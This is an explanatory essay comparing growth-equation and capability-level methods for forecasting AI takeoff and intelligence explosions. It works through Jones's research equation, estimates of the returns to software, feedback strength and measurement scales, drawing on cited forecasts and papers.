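# Growth models and capability levels as ways to forecast qualitative changes in AI

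## Two ways to forecast AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in important work to far beyond it. No such period has happened yet, and forecasters' estimates of its length range from months to decades. Most of the debate is about a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. AI companies already use AI to help with this research. Progress could accelerate sharply if the loop is strong enough, or slow and eventually stop if each improvement is much harder to achieve than the last.

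Forecasters have mostly used one of two kinds of model to predict AI takeoff. A growth model is a set of equations, usually from economics, that relate the rate of progress to inputs such as researchers, computing power ("compute") and existing technology. The modeller fits the parameters to past data and runs the equations forward. A capability-level model instead uses a series of levels, each a description of what an AI can do. The modeller estimates how long it will take to get from each level to the next.

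### One question, answered twice

Suppose an AI can do all the coding in an AI laboratory. How long will it be before an AI outperforms every human researcher there?

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a capability-level model to estimate the time between the first AI to master coding and the first to match the best human researchers. They first estimated how long human researchers would need to close this gap on their own, working only on software and with a fixed stock of chips. They gave a 15% chance that the first AI to master coding would already match the best researchers, and otherwise a median of four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10. Then they estimated the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. They put it at 5 when the AI coder arrives and 25 when the AI researcher does.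 At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of work would take just under ten months, and at 25 it would take about two. In their simulation, the multiplier rose from 5 to 25 over the period, and the median time was 0.3 years, or about four months. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 0.55 years for the same gap.

A growth model can't answer the opening question directly, because its equations have no variable for a coder or a researcher. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes how two earlier models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE from the research institute Epoch AI, represent AI research instead. The modeller splits the research into many tasks and estimates how much more "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) an AI needs to do 100% of them than to do 20%. The equations include these compute requirements but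 not what the tasks are. The automated share, which is the fraction of tasks AI can do, helps determine the total research input. A growth equation turns that input into better software, better software raises effective compute, and more effective compute raises the automated share again. To answer the opening question, the modeller would choose a share to represent "all the coding", let 100% represent the researcher, and calculate the time between the two.

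Other growth models start with an AI that has already automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used this assumption to study a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with compute and human researchers held fixed. Their parameters include the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further software research and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

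It is tempting to set these figures beside the four months and ask who expects the faster takeoff. The units do not match. Kokotajlo and Lifland's four years are years of human work on software with the chips frozen. A year of progress for Davidson and Houlden is a year at recent rates from software and compute together, so three of their years are a longer stretch of software work than three of Kokotajlo and Lifland's. Nor does a number of years of progress tell anyone what the AI at the end of them can do. For that, Davidson and Houlden borrowed an estimate from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggested that a million-fold gain might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and also significantly more capable. The last item on that list is the one that a capability-level forecaster cares about most, and it came from a person's judgement rather than from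 the growth equation. (They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.)

An AI's time horizon matters to both camps. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An AI with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks time horizons on a set of computer-based tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly three and a half months.

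Forecasters can extend a trend in time horizons, much as economists extend a series for output. They have also used the trend to predict when AI will reach a particular capability level. AI Futures Project extended it to the horizon they thought an "automated coder" would need, meaning an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. They had to estimate that horizon separately because the trend doesn't determine it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's designers, wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would need to be a hundred years.

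### Two meanings of "qualitative change"

When people predict that AI will soon change in kind and not merely in degree, they may be making either of two claims.

A forecast of qualitative change may be about performance, meaning that an AI will become able to do a kind of work that no number of copies of its predecessor could do. For example, suppose an AI can program and run any experiment but cannot tell which experiments are worth running, and a million copies conferring for a long time choose no better than one. The first AI that chooses well would then be a qualitative change in performance, even if it were slow and extremely expensive.

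The claim may instead be about the pace of progress and what determines it. A change of growth regime is a change in the relations that govern progress, so parameters fitted earlier no longer hold. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) reports an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who fitted two million years of estimated world output with a few periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. A farming-era economist with excellent data would have expected the next doubling to take nine centuries. Acceleration alone does not show that the regime has changed, since an equation with a feedback loop can produce accelerating growth with constant parameters.

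Performance can change without a change in the growth regime. Sandberg described a "linear takeover", in which human ability is constant and machine ability rises linearly from far below it. Some kinds of work may require more than a certain level of ability, which copies of a machine cannot reach by combining their abilities. Machines would then go from never doing that work to doing it on the day they pass the level, even though their ability keeps rising at the same rate.

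The growth regime can also change without any new ability. In another of Hanson's models, machines that can replace skilled workers are at first too expensive for anyone to buy, so firms buy ordinary computers, which make human workers more productive. Once the price falls far enough, firms start to buy the machines in place of workers. Factories can make machines much faster than people can raise and train children, so the economy begins to double in months instead of years, even though the machines do nothing that people could not already do. Yudkowsky (2013) used this model in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to distinguish an economic speed-up from an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that Hanson did not try to model an agent smarter than any existing human, or to ask whether such an agent could invent a still smarter one.

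So a forecaster can be right about one kind of change and wrong about the other. AI might develop excellent scientific judgement without accelerating progress, and even if AI labour doubles every month, it might not be useful for anything new.

### From Good's argument to Bostrom's formula

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper, without using any mathematics. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

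Good gave a reason to expect that each machine can improve on the last, but he gave no equation and no reason to expect the improvements to be large or quick. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine builds a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. His argument also starts from a capability level, the ultraintelligent machine, and reaches a conclusion about growth, so each of the two forecasting methods in effect corresponds to one part of his reasoning.

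In 2010, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" and reviewed the many existing models of economic growth, population, cities and computing. His firmest finding was that even slightly increasing returns in a growth model can produce radical growth. But he also noted "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

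Sandberg's survey includes many models of explosive growth, but he meant that they don't explain how a machine might become smarter than its designers, or what it could then do. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, for example, treats AIs as additional members of the computer science community, whose labour makes computing cheaper, so more AIs can be bought. The model starts when machines reach near-human ability and tracks the amount of research labour from then on, but its equations cover neither question. Sandberg thought this might be the hardest problem in the field, because it seems to require an understanding of superhuman minds in general, or at least some way to bound their capacities and rates of growth.

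Three years later, Yudkowsky took up Sandberg's remark and recast the problem as one of returns, asking how much more thinking an AI gets back when it invests its thinking in making itself think better. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces. If k is below 1, the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, it resembles the steady compounding of the world economy, and if k is far above 1, it is the explosion Good described. Yudkowsky left the value of k for AI as an open problem.

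The best-known formula came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. At first it comes from human engineers, but later some of it, perhaps most, comes from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort the next gain in intelligence takes. If effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast. If both double, it rises at the same rate as before. Bostrom argued that recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because a machine that could read with understanding could quickly absorb everything people have written. One reply is that developers are unlikely to leave such an easy gain unused until machines reach that level. The history of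 language models supports this reply, at least for reading, because developers trained them on much of the public internet well before the models could do most professional work.

Bostrom's formula helps organise the question but doesn't settle it, because it specifies no unit of intelligence and no values for either term. Both kinds of forecaster can be seen as supplying what it leaves out. Growth modellers write equations for how research input rises as AI improves and how much harder each further gain becomes, then estimate the parameters from past data. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered one gap between capability levels at a time. Their four years of unaided human work correspond to recalcitrance, and their multiplier, which rises from 5 to 25, corresponds to optimization power.

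Probably no one has yet supplied the model that Sandberg found missing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) observed that recent growth models of AI research often track AI's computational efficiency, meaning how much AI work a unit of compute yields. He would call the growth they describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He accepted it as a rough lower bound, since an AI could also do research on its own intelligence, but said that the lack of a model of an *intelligence* explosion remains an important gap.

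### What depends on the choice of method

The two methods use different evidence. According to AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on trends in how efficiently AIs can reach the same performance as before. The AI Futures forecasters focus instead on research taste, meaning skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Even very precise measurements of efficiency could reveal little about research taste.

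The two kinds of model therefore have different warning signs, and either could appear first. In a growth model, the warning sign is that successive doublings of efficiency take less and less time, whatever jobs AI can or cannot do. In a capability-level model, it would be more alarming if senior scientists at a laboratory began to defer to an AI about which experiments to run, even in a year when efficiency rose at its usual rate.

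Forecast dates also depend on the method, sometimes more than on new evidence. When the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, its median date for full automation of coding moved back by roughly three to five years, and the forecasters said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the replacement because a single parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could shift the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model avoids that parameter, but it does not treat coding and research taste as separate skills, so it cannot address the question about the coder and the researcher. For that reason, its author reads it as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how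 takeoff unfolds afterwards.

There is some evidence that the choice matters less than this suggests. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating three trends: time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. It was surprised that the three dates nearly agreed. The evidence is limited because the same few people chose the parameters for all three forecasts, and they acknowledged that they might have unintentionally favoured the answer they already held. The agreement also concerns only the arrival of the coder. For the period between the automated coder and superintelligence, Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that point than evidence about the value of any parameter.

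## How growth models produce an intelligence explosion

Most growth models of AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this equation, progress slows down forever if the number of human researchers is fixed. Modellers produce an intelligence explosion by replacing the human researchers with AIs, whose number rises as software improves.

### Jones's equation

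The equation relates the speed of technological progress to the number of researchers and the technology they already have:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI research, it usually stands for software efficiency, or AI work per unit of compute. dA/dt is how fast A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, describes how the speed of progress depends on the number of people doing research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and coordination takes up more of their time. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

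The symbol β (beta) describes how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology improves, which economists call fishing out. The effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 24% if β is 0.4 and about 43% if β is 0.8. Yet economies grew at a roughly constant rate through the twentieth century. Jones's explanation, as Ord describes it, is that better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

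The equation also implies that, for technology to grow at a steady rate, L^λ must rise in proportion to A^β. Technology then doubles λ/β times each time the number of researchers doubles. When A stands for software efficiency, this ratio is called the returns to software, r. Modellers usually define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Under steady growth, this definition also gives λ/β.

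### Replacing the researchers with AI

Suppose that AIs can do every task in AI research. The amount of research labour is then the stock of compute, C, multiplied by software efficiency, so L = C × A. Solomonoff made essentially the same substitution in his 1985 model, and the roboticist Hans Moravec later did so too. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (C × A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

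and dividing by A again gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Better software now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises the growth rate in proportion to A^λ. It also uses up the easy ideas, which lowers the growth rate in proportion to A^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, even though the stock of compute never changes. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

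The result depends heavily on the substitution L = C × A, under which doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the staff, whatever the research problem. This is why Ord would call the result a labour explosion.

### A worked example

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r = 1.5 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.2) times as long as the last, or about 87%. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years, at which point A reaches infinity. This is called a finite-time singularity.

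If β is raised to 0.8 and everything else stays the same, r is 0.75. Each doubling then takes 2^0.2 times as long as the last, or about 15% longer, and A never reaches infinity.

| β (with λ = 0.6) | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 87% as long | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | equally long | 10 years | 20 years |
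| 0.8 | 0.75 | 115% as long | 20 years | 101 years |

A single parameter, β, determines which kind of future the model predicts, and the futures could be hard to tell apart early on. The first three doublings take 2.6 years if β is 0.4 and 3.5 years if it is 0.8, a difference that a forecaster with noisy data might not notice. But a million-fold gain takes seven years with the lower β and a century with the higher one.

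r determines whether progress accelerates, but not when the singularity occurs. An r of 1.5 could also come from λ = 1 and β = 0.67, in which case each doubling takes 79% as long as the last and A reaches infinity after 4.8 years.

Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. In the worked example, his exponent is 1.2 when the returns to software are 1.5, and 0.8 when they are 0.75. The exponent and the returns both pass 1 where λ equals β, but otherwise readers can't compare them directly.

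Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explained the same mechanism without exponents in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their toy model, progress consists of research papers, and every AI writes one paper a month. A laboratory starts with one AI and needs two papers to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the three doublings need only 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, the laboratory reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of AIs writing them has doubled.

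### Estimates of the returns to software

AI does not yet do all the research at any laboratory, so modellers estimate r from research done by people. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Under steady growth, this ratio equals λ/β. Forethought applies this method to computer algorithms in general. Over several decades, the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 4. Forethought puts very little weight on this estimate, since a national count of programmers is a crude measure of the effort that went into algorithms.

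Researchers at Epoch AI used more careful statistical methods to estimate r for particular fields, measuring input by the number of researchers in each. For image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, they estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these fields to frontier AI.

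Forethought then adjusted the figures by judgement. Epoch AI measured training efficiency, but developers also improve models after the main training run and make them run faster. These gains multiply those from better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as distinct from more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. Forethought's best guess was therefore between 1 and 4. But the historical data come from years when researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. To allow for this, Forethought lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

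Any of these adjustments could move r across 1. The allowance for new abilities is particularly important for forecasting qualitative changes in performance. Forethought thinks new abilities matter much more than efficiency gains, but the calculation accounts for new abilities only with a guessed factor of two.

More recent estimates are no more decisive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its own estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Davidson and Houlden, whose forecast of compressed AI progress depends on r.

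| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

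All the ranges include 1 except Ho and Whitfill's range for language models, which lies just above 1. That exception deserves some weight because language models are the systems most likely to automate AI research. It isn't conclusive, though, because language models developed while compute was growing rapidly.

Tadepalli argued that most earlier work measured the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can employ depends on the compute needed to run a model, whereas the usual data concern the compute needed to train one. His main source used the prices of openly available models to estimate how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions had fallen, after removing the effect of better hardware. The answer was a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because it came from few models over a short period, he pooled it with three estimates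 from training and arrived at a factor of 2.5. Staff at frontier laboratories had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so r was barely above 1. When he varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, r exceeded 1 in 56% of his simulations. (He also thinks that r above 1 is not enough, because AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly as well.)

Much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how fast software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several published estimates of the yearly gain. One is a factor of 2.5 for pretraining, the main phase of training, at frontier scale. Another is a factor of 3 for pretraining, and a third is a factor of 10 for the whole development process. If research input triples each year, as the paper assumes, these estimates imply r values of 0.83, 1 and 2.1, respectively.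 Modellers who agree on everything else could therefore predict a fizzle or an explosion depending on which estimate they use.

There is also little evidence on what happens to r when compute stops growing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether cognitive labour can replace research compute. If it can, a growing AI workforce could think harder about each experiment and run fewer of them. If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, most of the extra AI researchers would have to wait for compute. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from fixed proportions to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

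Forethought gives some reasons for optimism about research with fixed compute. Better software lets experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms improved pretraining by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. If new algorithms need ever more training compute before they help, AIs with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent algorithms they couldn't use. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because laboratories expected to have more compute every year, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without additional compute. AIs doing research with a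 fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look, though nobody knows what they would find.

### How strong the feedback is now

The condition that r must be above 1 applies when AIs do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration on its own while people still do part of the work. The answer depends on how much a better AI improves research, how much that research improves software, and how much better software improves the next AI.

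They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number. Past data suggest that tripling effective compute raises a model's score by about seven points, and they assumed that tripling software efficiency would do the same. They also assumed a return to research of 1, which means that research effort must triple with each tripling of efficiency to keep progress at the same pace. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if a seven-point gain triples research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort for each point.

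Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure using data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seemed to be getting stronger.

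They described the calculation as "very rough", and changing several of its inputs could change the answer. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even the top of that range, a doubling, would be only about 4% a point over 16 points. Engineers' productivity is also only part of research effort, since experiments need compute as well as labour.

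However, the 9% probably understates the current effect of each extra point, because it is an average over more than a year and the effect has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues used a factor of 3 a year, which gives 15%. With the factor of 10 that they also cite, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%.

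The result therefore does not show that the feedback is weak. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, wrote in a note for METR that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's condition also leaves out the money that better AI earns. Companies can spend that money on more chips and data, so AI progress could accelerate even if software feedback alone were too weak.

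### Acceleration without a singularity

In the equation for fully automated research, A reaches infinity at a definite date whenever it grows faster than exponentially. Ord showed that this is a consequence of putting a fixed exponent on A. He considered what happens if the speed of progress depends on A in some other way, such as

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at all times. Ord thinks AI research might follow an equation like this if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew. But he considers this a narrow possibility and puts more emphasis on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

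Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, an AI must design a successor and wait for it to train, which can take months. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. If it can never fall below a month, there are at most twelve cycles in a year. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity on any date, no matter how large the gains are. For example, suppose A starts at 10 and each cycle adds the square of its current value. A continuous version of this rule would have a singularity. With one cycle a month, A rises to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million, and it keeps growing very quickly but remains finite.

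So a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Solomonoff, for example, supposed that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, for a total of four years. If the trips instead took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the generation time would still approach zero, but the total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity. When the total is finite, the gain from each trip can even get smaller, as long as A keeps growing without bound.

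Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A new technology for making chips can take decades, and a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Forethought had already proposed that AIs could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could make each run a third as long and still make the model ten times as large in terms of effective compute. Ord accepts that this would speed things up but expects training times to reach a minimum eventually.

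He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research. The growth rate would climb as AIs took over and shortened the loop. Once the loop couldn't get any shorter, progress would be exponential again but much faster, until it levelled off near some limit. In the worked example with β at 0.4, the twentieth doubling takes about 26 days. If AIs can't complete a cycle of research and training in that time, each cycle would have to produce more than one doubling, or the equation would no longer hold.

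The same analysis implies that measuring returns over a finite period, however precisely, can't show whether a process will end in a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation. The outcome depends on how A behaves at every level above the present one. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after that. A forecaster who assumed a fixed exponent would infer that a singularity was coming. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would never be one. Ord still counts a measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion, and he recommends also looking at how far and how quickly the generation time is falling. He suggests that governments could require frontier laboratories to report it.

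### How far the equation has to hold

Those who use these models can reply that their forecasts don't depend on the singularity. Ord makes this case himself, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. An animal population may grow exponentially for many generations before it runs short of food, and an exponential equation is useful for those generations even though it eventually fails. In the same way, an equation with a singularity may describe AI progress well up to some limit, and it might cover an enormous range of efficiency even if it holds for only a few years. In the worked example, A rises a million-fold in 7.2 years, compared with 20 years under steady exponential growth. A modeller can keep that prediction and discard everything after it, including the singularity.

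I find no fault with this as a defence of the mathematics, but it makes the forecast depend on where the limit is.

 

In the accelerating version of the example, five doublings (a 32-fold gain) take 3.9 years, compared with five years under steady exponential growth. If returns to software fell below 1 after those doublings, few people would call this growth an explosion.

Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because research cannot improve software that has reached its physical limits. But it sees no good reason to expect the first AI that can automate AI research to be close to those limits. Humans still gain from larger populations and more specialisation, and that AI will probably need far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. Both suggest a lot of room for improvement.

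Growth could also slow well before it reaches any physical limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some parts of the software but not others. Suppose two processes each use half of a system's compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the whole system would become only twice as efficient. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. Forecasters can't tell from past growth rates which processes AI will be able to improve.

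Progress could still be fast if r were below 1. Forethought considered a case in which r is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows from the start, but efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in the first year.

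## How the choice of measure makes progress look gradual or sudden

The equations so far describe software efficiency, which has an obvious unit. Anyone modeling the growth of AI's abilities must first choose a number to represent them, because ability has no such unit, and the shape of the curve depends on that choice.

### Putting a number on ability

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses processor performance to measure intelligence. In this model, AI grows exponentially while human engineers improve it. Once it matches the engineers, its own growing intelligence replaces theirs, and the model heads toward a singularity in finite time. The predicted date depends only on the initial growth rate and on how far human intelligence is above the AI's current level. The human level is, according to the paper, "extremely hard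 to measure correctly". If processor performance doubles every two years, overestimating that level by a factor of a thousand makes the predicted date twenty years too late. Even with a perfect estimate, the date would still depend on the assumption that a processor twice as fast is twice as intelligent.

According to Ord, people disagree about what to measure, and even if they agreed, they might not know how to put numbers on it.

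AI researchers usually measure ability with benchmarks, each of which records the fraction of a set of tasks that an AI can do. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles discussed below, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a proper measure would divide ability by inputs such as training data and compute. A modeller who preferred benchmarks would still have to decide how much weight to give different kinds of task, such as chemistry and chess.

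The second difficulty, which gets less attention, is that a ranking does not measure the gaps between systems. Everyone may agree that system C is better than B, and B is better than A, without knowing whether the step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B. A growth model requires the relative sizes of these steps, because its parameters describe how the size of the next gain depends on the level already reached.

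Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, pointed out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence by its logarithm. He called this a quibble and assumed "an appropriate and reasonable scale", but the choice of scale matters for forecasting, as Ord's example of chess shows.

Chess players have Elo ratings. Underneath these is a simple model that gives each player a strength, such that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, with constants chosen so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Suppose a program gains 400 points every eight years and we compare it throughout with the same opponent. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

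| Year | Elo points above or below the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line, while the odds of winning rise exponentially. The share of games won hardly changes for eight years, rises quickly for sixteen and then levels off. Ord notes that papers sometimes contrast chess, where AI has improved "only" linearly, with fields where it has improved exponentially. The improvement in chess could equally be described as exponential if it were measured by the odds.

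The choice of measure also affects what a modeller infers about research. For the same chess program, a growth equation fitted to the odds gives a constant growth rate, while one fitted to the ratings shows each gain of 400 points as a smaller percentage than the last. A modeller who uses the ratings may therefore conclude that new ideas in chess programming are getting harder to find.

### What survives a change of scale

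Let A be one measure of ability and let B be its logarithm. If A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = k, and B grows linearly. If A follows the faster equation dA/dt = A log A, then dB/dt = B, and B grows exponentially. So the same progress can be faster than exponential when measured by A but only exponential when measured by B. Whether returns are increasing or diminishing, and whether progress has recently sped up, also depend on the choice of measure.

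The choice of measure could matter for regulation. Ord lists restrictions that governments or companies might place on AI that improves AI, including limits on how much capability may increase per month. Under a 10% monthly limit, a chess program rated 3,000 could gain 300 points if the limit applied to ratings, multiplying its odds against a given opponent by more than five, but only about 17 points if it applied to those odds.

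The ranking of systems and the date on which an AI passes a fixed level are the same on any sensible scale. If a program first beats the world champion in May, that date does not depend on whether we record ratings or odds.

Singularities also survive some changes of measure. If A grows without bound by some date, its logarithm does too. Ord calls two measures "similar" when each grows without bound whenever the other does, and he shows that the condition for a singularity picks out the same processes on both. This result about singularities is the most robust one growth modellers have, but hardly any of them expects a singularity to happen, and the acceleration they do expect can disappear on a logarithmic scale.

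Capability-level models only partly avoid the need to choose a measure. A level such as "can do all the coding in a laboratory" needs no numerical scale, so a forecast of its date can be right or wrong whatever unit anyone uses. But judging whether progress is accelerating requires some measure of the distance between levels. If successive levels arrive after four years, then two, then one, progress has accelerated only if the levels are about equally far apart. Forecasters who date a level by extending a trend, such as one in time horizons, have also chosen a scale. Whether a time horizon can represent the level at all is a separate question.

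### Infinity on one scale and 100% on another

Two measures of the same ability need not be similar in Ord's sense. His example compares the percentage of tasks a system gets right with its mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for machines. The latter is the average time a system can work before it makes a mistake.

Suppose an AI gets 90% of a set of tasks right, and its score rises by one percentage point a year. It fails once in ten tasks at first, once in twenty after five years (at 95%), and once in a hundred after nine years (at 99%). In the tenth year it stops failing, and the average number of tasks between failures, A, becomes infinite. A modeller who had only the failure data would find that they fit dA/dt ∝ A² perfectly. This equation has a finite-time singularity, and a forecast based on it would correctly put the singularity in year ten, when the score rises by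 one more point to 100%.

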